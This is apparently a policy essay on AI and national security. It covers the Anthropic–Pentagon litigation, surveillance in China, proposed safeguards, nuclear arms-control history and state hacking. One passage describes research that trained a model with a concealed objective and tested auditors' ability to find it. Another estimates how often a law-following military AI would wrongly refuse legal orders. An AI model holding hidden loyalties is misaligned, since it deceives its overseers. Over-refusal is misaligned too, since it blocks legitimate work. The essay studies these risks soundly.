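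Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". An army that can't inspect a model for hidden loyalties does have reason to worry about who trained it. But the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The worry is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models, but a weak reason to exclude only the supplier that had criticised the government.

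The war with Iran may have made judges more cautious. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Congress also got less information than it might have wanted. Judge Lin found that Hegseth's letters to congressional committees didn't describe any milder measures he had considered, although the law allowed the designation only if milder measures weren't reasonably available.

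Together, the rulings leave the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply, but Judge Lin's order permanently blocks the wider measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this as the difference between rejecting a supplier's terms and using other powers to punish the supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when the congressional record suggests that the law was meant for different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s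 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. A victory would lift the designation but wouldn't require the Pentagon to use Claude again.

### Whose veto?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own limits, a few executives would in effect be writing rules of war, and those rules could change when a company changed hands. Michael said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond enforcing those limits, but a commander could reasonably object even to having to call. Davidson and colleagues count AI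 executives among the most likely coup plotters, so companies are not obviously safer guardians of military AI than governments.

However, a company that refuses to sell has little veto power if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said the Pentagon could, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The refusal would matter more if one company's models were far better than all the others, so anyone who expects a single project to pull decisively ahead should take the Pentagon's complaint more seriously than the present market justifies.

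A "lawful use" standard provides less democratic control than it seems to, because the executive often decides for itself what is lawful. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, released in 2023, acknowledged that American agencies buy commercial data about Americans, including their phones' locations. Agencies could use AI to combine this data into profiles of almost everybody without breaking any clear rule.

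Congress could settle both questions by passing laws on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The limits would come from elected lawmakers, as Hegseth's argument seems to require, and would apply to every supplier. Until Congress does so, a company's freedom to refuse is worth keeping as an imperfect check, because the other checks are weak. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business threatened that freedom much more than the loss of a contract would have.

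### Surveillance in China

In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered its mobile app for a 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app helped police collect personal details and flagged people for them to investigate. Some of its rules were simple. If someone drove a car registered to another person, for example, the police were supposed to find out why.

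In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government documents as the *China Cables*. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

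Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and other security jobs in about a year while it was building the platform. The software helped choose the victims, but the state still needed people to question and guard them. The case supports the fear that AI makes repression easier to direct, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can make human enforcers unnecessary.

Other research suggests that surveillance also changes what a government does for its people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times, and found that local governments then arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology then reduced protest.

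Surveillance didn't prevent all protest in China. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. Police used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

American agencies could buy much of the same technology, but the United States and China differ more in what happens when somebody objects. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and the Communist Party controls the courts. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could hardly have criticised the defence minister in public, sued him and won even one of its cases.

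### Safeguards and their costs

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, especially those working for the government, to refuse illegal orders. This would preserve some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide by refusing such orders. It also fits Hegseth's principle better than a company's own limits do, because legislatures write the law.

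A military AI that refuses illegal orders would also refuse some legal ones by mistake, which would be a serious problem. Suppose it receives a million orders, 100 of them illegal. If it refuses 99 per cent of the illegal orders and 1 per cent of the legal ones, it will stop 99 illegal orders and about 10,000 legal ones. No army would accept that in a war. The AI could send doubtful orders to military lawyers instead of refusing them, but the lawyers would spend nearly all their time on legal orders, and some attacks would be over before the lawyers answered.

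Somebody must also tell the AI what the law means. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal. To avoid going along with torture, an AI would have had to overrule them, and so act as a court. Such systems may be most useful in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote.

Audits could look for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. A serious audit of a secret system would therefore need similar access, which gives foreign spies more people to recruit. Auditors also need protection from the leaders they investigate.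 In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and want AI projects to share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders. Using several suppliers costs more and gives attackers more companies to break into, but it makes a model with a hidden loyalty less likely to control every critical system. If the branches of government shared access, Congress and the courts could check the executive's claims with tools as good as the executive's.

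These drawbacks are most serious in a war, when a few minutes' delay can lose a battle and a leak can help the enemy. They are much less serious when military AI is used inside the United States, where waiting for a judge would rarely help China. A sensible compromise might be to give commanders more freedom abroad and require independent approval before the same systems are used against people at home.

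The United States briefly had something like shared access. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, to supply Claude to all three branches. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology six months later, the GSA suspended the company's models on the platform it runs for agencies. Congress and the courts would need their own contracts, and probably their own computers, to be sure of keeping an AI system against the president's wishes.

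## What the nuclear arms race shows

People on different sides of the debate over AI rivalry draw on the nuclear arms race. The commission that advised Congress to race for human-level AI called for a Manhattan Project, MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, and supporters of a treaty cite Cold War inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. That history is relevant to whether a lead lasts, what drives a race and when rivals accept limits.

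### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months. The Americans responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

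The United States had very few atomic bombs to threaten anyone with. According to figures the government later released, the stockpile held 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and only specially modified bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

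American leaders also chose not to use their nuclear monopoly as fully as they could have. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls this restraint striking and sees much less of it in Washington today.

This is only a weak test of Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead in superintelligence would be decisive, since superintelligence might do things that 50 bombs couldn't. But it shows that a country can invent a powerful weapon years before it has enough of them for a decisive advantage, and the Soviet Union used those years to catch up.

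The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the CIA expected. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets had closely copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz includes in the review, concludes that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas. If so, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner wanted to do with a lead.

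### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers proposed giving up the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report recommended that an international agency control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any government that had its own such plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was secretly diverting material.

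President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added to it swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States was still armed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months and settle the controls later, which would have required the United States to disarm before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Even if both had complied fully, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviets would not have tested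 one. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement.

Researchers disagree about the main reason the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe, as Hatz summarises them, blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have refused any terms.

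If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that freezes an American lead. That would be a problem for Amodei's entente, which offers rivals a share of the benefits after they stop competing, and a smaller problem for MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave Chinese models slightly behind.

Ferguson is more hopeful. He accepts that the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and fears an American attack. The Soviet Union was also behind and fearful in 1946, but it decided to build a bomb. A better reason for hope is that Chinese AI is much closer to American AI than the Soviets were to a bomb then. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. China is near parity in models but far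 from it in compute.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon forecast a large Soviet missile force, and politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of such a force, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights, and the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

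New satellites photographed far more of it, and the estimates collapsed.

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| **1958 forecast for 1961 or 1962** | 500 |
| **June 1961 estimate** | 50 to 100 launchers |
| **September 1961 estimate** | 10 to 25 launchers |
| **Historians' usual figure for 1961** | 4 launchers |

By then Kennedy was president and had sped up the American programmes. He didn't reverse this when the gap disappeared. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Defence secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

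The false forecast helped to start the programme, but most of the building came after satellites had exposed the mistake. Domestic politics kept the programme large, as McNamara was also trying to hold off the Air Force and its allies in Congress, who wanted many more Minutemen. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness. The Soviet Union then began a real build-up, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

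### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wrote down equations for this kind of race. If *x* is one state's stock of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*.

The left side is how fast the first state's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the rival's arms, *ax* is how much the cost of its existing arms slows that growth, and *g* is its hostility, or whatever would make it arm even if the rival had no arms. The rival has a matching equation.

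Suppose the two states are alike, with *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 10. Arms stop growing when *x* = *y* and the right side is zero, which gives

*x* = *g* / (*a* − *k*) = 10 / 0.5 = 20.

Each state's arms settle at 20. If hostility rises to 15 in both states, each settles at 30. If it rises to 15 in only one, that state settles at about 26.7, and its rival rises to 23.3 without having become any more hostile. Critics of race talk worry about a similar effect, in which speeches in Washington lead China to build more. But if *k* is greater than *a*, each state's reaction to the other outweighs the restraint from costs, and arms grow without limit.

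Richardson's model has fitted real arms races poorly. His best case was the military spending of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913, where a handful of data points fell nearly on a straight line. Researchers who tried the equations on American and Soviet budgets mostly found that each country's spending followed its own previous spending more closely than its rival's. The equations have fitted India and Pakistan somewhat better. Another difficulty is that governments react to what they think a rival has, and in 1961 the United States was responding to hundreds of Soviet missiles that didn't exist.

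The strategist Albert Wohlstetter doubted that the superpowers had been in an action-reaction race. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, made by American defence secretaries in the 1960s and early 1970s, with what the Soviets later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top was too high only nine times. For about a decade, the United States had usually underestimated Soviet forces. He also argued that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen over much of the period, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which each side builds more because it fears the other. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later made the same complaint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

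Wohlstetter's figures start just after the missile gap, when analysts had good reason to avoid another embarrassing overestimate. They count missiles and bombers but include little about the warheads or defences that Americans worried about later in the decade. He was right that fear of a rival doesn't always lead to exaggeration. But his evidence doesn't rule out a slower Soviet reaction to American weapons, because the Soviet build-up he described came after the United States had ordered more than 1,600 new missiles.

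### Restraint in one weapon, a race in another

In the late 1960s both superpowers were developing missile defences and missiles that could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. They agreed to limit the defences but not the number of warheads, which grew.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile was dangerous because it made striking first more effective. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500. With ten warheads per missile, it could aim two warheads at each enemy silo using 200 missiles, and have 800 left. Missile submarines would still survive to retaliate, but in a crisis both sides would have more reason to fire their silo-based missiles first.

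The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and the two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on them. This was partly because satellites could count silos and see a defence's huge radars years before they worked, but couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

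The other reason was that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads. In 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspections that the Soviets were sure to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on making and deploying them, but not on testing them, so that they could catch up. The Americans began deploying multiple warheads that year, and the Soviets followed in the mid-1970s. By 1980 the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads as in 1970. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead.

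The Pentagon had justified the extra warheads largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The treaty removed most of that threat, but the programme continued.

The limits on defence did last until 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty. The Soviet Union had broken them by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the 2002 withdrawal and the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019 as cases in which presidents decided that an agreement no longer served national security.

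### A ban that nobody could check

A month before the ABM Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention banned a whole class of weapons and did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

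This history casts serious doubt on the idea that one country's restraint will reassure another. The United States publicly ended its biological weapons program first and destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its own. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders also believed this, the two countries were in a trust dilemma, and inspections might have saved the ban. But inspections could only have exposed the Soviet program if its leaders simply wanted a secret advantage.

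### What inspectors counted

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union was willing to let inspectors in. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991, while inspectors watched.

American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The inspectors measured what came out of the gate and could X-ray some of the containers, which let them tell the two missiles apart. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from this treaty that inspections work better when people can tell a permitted system from a banned one.

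Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty counted missiles and launchers but didn't track the nuclear warheads, which each country could remove and keep. Their right to inspect ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty collapsed five years later.

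New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It went further than the INF Treaty by letting inspectors check the number of warheads on missiles. They could visit bases with deployed weapons ten times a year, pick a missile at short notice and count the objects on its front end. The hosts could cover these objects to hide their design. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

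Ten visits a year is a small sample, but it would have made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year. The chance of their finding at least one overloaded missile would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

in the first year, and about 88 per cent over two years. A country that overloaded only a few missiles might get away with it, but a few missiles would make little difference to forces of this size.

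The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Russia seems to have mostly kept to the limits without inspections or data exchanges, perhaps because exceeding them would have cost money and invited an American response.

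### Since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he let the deadline pass and then called for a new treaty, as Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*.

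Both countries have spare warheads in storage, and many of their missiles could carry more warheads than they do now. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each country could add.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based missiles** | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| **Submarines** | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 at most | 200 to 300 |
| **Bombers** | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

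Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but loading the submarines would take many months because each must return to port. If both countries added every warhead they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if America began adding warheads, Russia could do so faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

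Although there is a reasonable case for having let New START expire, doing so put no limit on China and ended any chance of reviving the inspections in Russia. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty, so an extension would have bound only the United States. He also quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, who said that limits from 2010 no longer made sense when another nuclear power, evidently meaning China, was expanding so quickly. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that China has about 620 warheads and could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by around 2030.

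For now, the New START limits depend on statements that don't quite match. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 12 February that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*). Christopher Yeaw of the State Department, when asked, said he knew of no informal deal to keep to them (*No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

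Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI. Before the meeting, Trump said that the three countries were uniquely placed to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but contains no numbers, date or inspections and doesn't mention AI. In Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair while its arsenal is so much smaller.

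Nuclear talks used to continue, at least sometimes, despite other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is no longer true. Russia now wants its overall relations with the other side to improve before it will negotiate, and in 2024 China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. This is a bad sign for an AI dialogue that grew out of trade negotiations.

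### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like Eisenhower, governments judging an AI rival have only partial intelligence, which they can't publish. They also face companies and politicians who gain from a frightening estimate, and a rival that may want to look stronger or weaker than it is. SALT I is also a warning to anyone drafting limits on AI. It limited missile silos, which satellites could count, and the superpowers put more warheads on the missiles inside them. Countries that agreed to limit training compute would have a similar reason to put more effort into better algorithms.

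The most popular comparison is between advanced chips and enriched uranium, because both are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, in the work Hatz reviews, defend controls on chips but admit that the comparison has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Model weights have no nuclear equivalent. Fuchs gave the Soviets the design of a bomb, but they still needed years to produce the plutonium, whereas a spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

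AI differs from nuclear weapons most in who builds it and why. People have built far more nuclear weapons than nuclear power stations. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts 12,187 warheads, while Ferguson puts the number of working reactors at 436. Governments paid for the weapons and got no income from them, which is why Richardson could assume that a larger arsenal would slow further building. Frontier models make money, so one data centre can help to pay for the next. The *a* in Richardson's equation, which represents this slowing effect, could therefore be close to zero or even negative, and then any reaction to a rival would make the build-up grow without limit. Investors may lose patience and slow the build-up, but this differs from taxpayers tiring of the expense and has little to do with what China is doing.

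There was also much less doubt in 1945 about what the new technology could do, since anyone could see photographs of Hiroshima. Governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon and how dangerous it would be. Several of the works in Hatz's review give this disagreement as a reason not to expect an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

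Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from plans that failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One paper in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines a nuclear-style security dilemma with a race for a patent. In their model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending more on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. This would probably not have been apparent from a nuclear analogy alone.

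The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is, because Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely or recommending a policy. Writers who think the comparison is simply a mistake have little reason to do either. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

Speed may be the hardest difference for diplomats to overcome. Ferguson wants the United States and China to set up a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos while these are still the only two countries that matter. He also cites Anthropic's estimate, from spring 2026, that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Negotiators took about three years to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it came into force nearly two years later.

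## What two decades of state hacking show

Much of national-security AI is software, so the history of state hacking may be a better guide to it than the history of nuclear weapons. A government that discovers an unknown flaw in a popular program can spy through it for years without its rivals noticing. But a rival may find the same flaw, and anyone who steals the attack code can use it immediately. Outsiders can't count cyberweapons, which also makes agreements to limit hacking difficult.

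### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself), damaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed how fast the centrifuges spun while showing their operators normal readings, so machines broke down and the engineers didn't know why. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

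The Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It found that the attack slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but didn't stop Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from growing. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years, and that some experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of a serious setback was inconclusive and that the attack had made Iran more careful about protecting its plants. By the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

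The administration's estimate is probably too high, since officials who approve an operation have a motive to believe it worked. Even a six-month delay would give some support to the idea of deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. But the attackers needed detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment, and the method lost most of its value once the Iranians knew about it.

It is harder to say whether Stuxnet spurred Iran to build its own hacking forces, but it probably sped up a programme that Iran would have built anyway. In 2012 Iran's supreme leader created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace, and hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iranian hackers also disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks and other companies. In a 2013 briefing that The Intercept later published, the NSA described the bank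 attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme and said that Iran had learned from an earlier cyberattack on its own oil industry. However, Iranian hackers were already active in 2009, when mass protests gave the government domestic reasons to want control of the internet.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers. Former employees told *The Washington Post* that the tool produced extraordinary intelligence and that the agency kept the Windows flaw it exploited from Microsoft for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, and two other governments soon used it.

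| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| **Days after Microsoft's fix** | 59 | 105 |
| **Government that Washington blamed** | North Korea | Russia |
| **Main victims** | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Ukraine, then multinational companies |
| **Estimated damage** | $4 billion to $8 billion | $10 billion |

WannaCry locked files and demanded a ransom, forcing British hospitals and surgeries to cancel about 19,000 appointments. NotPetya looked like ransomware but simply destroyed data, and it cost the drug company Merck about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. These totals are rough, and EternalBlue does not account for all of them, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

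The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools as early as March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after watching an American attack. If so, the NSA lost part of its advantage because using the tools let a target copy them.

A rival can also find a flaw independently. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and the code for exploiting them, and estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of losing a given secret within five years would be

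1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of reported flaws instead and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the chance of losing the secret within five years rises to 67 per cent. So a government could reasonably expect a hidden flaw to last for years, but it couldn't know whether a rival had already found it.

In November 2017, the American government published its rules for deciding which software flaws to disclose. The rules still let agencies keep a flaw secret when they judge the intelligence valuable enough. EternalBlue stopped working on computers whose owners installed Microsoft's fix, but no single fix would protect people from a stolen AI model that could keep finding new flaws.

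### The agreement between Obama and Xi

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement would not have forbidden that theft.

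The security company FireEye published the best-known test of the agreement in June 2016. It counted 262 network break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or otherwise served Chinese interests. Of those break-ins, 182 were in the United States. The number of active break-ins per month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

FireEye saw that fall of more than 80 per cent begin in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and public exposure may explain part of the decline. The threat of sanctions may explain more, since officials told reporters shortly before the 2015 summit that they were preparing sanctions.

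Xi also had domestic reasons to rein in the hackers. He was reorganising the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, and some military hackers were apparently stealing for private clients on the side. Or Chinese intelligence may have moved the work to more skilled teams that FireEye didn't notice. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, and it still found 13 Chinese groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

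The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from companies in at least a dozen countries, partly by hacking the firms that ran those companies' computers. The United States had begun a trade war with China that year, so Beijing had less to gain from complying, but the charges also covered hacking from before the tariffs.

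Later Chinese campaigns had other aims. In 2024 American agencies said that a group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport systems, in some cases for at least five years, probably to prepare for sabotage in a war. The 2015 agreement didn't cover that either. The agreement also created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline, much like the AI incident channel of 2026, but neither stopped the hacking.

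### Voluntary norms and persistent engagement

The other attempt at restraint in 2015 took place at the United Nations, where experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. These include not knowingly damaging another country's critical infrastructure, not attacking its emergency response teams, and encouraging people to report software flaws. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

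Supporters of the norms can reply that customs take decades to form, and that victims need an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. But the norms did not prevent NotPetya, which came 18 months after the General Assembly's vote. They have no inspectors or penalties, and the one on infrastructure applies only to attacks that break international law, so states can dispute whether it covers a given attack.

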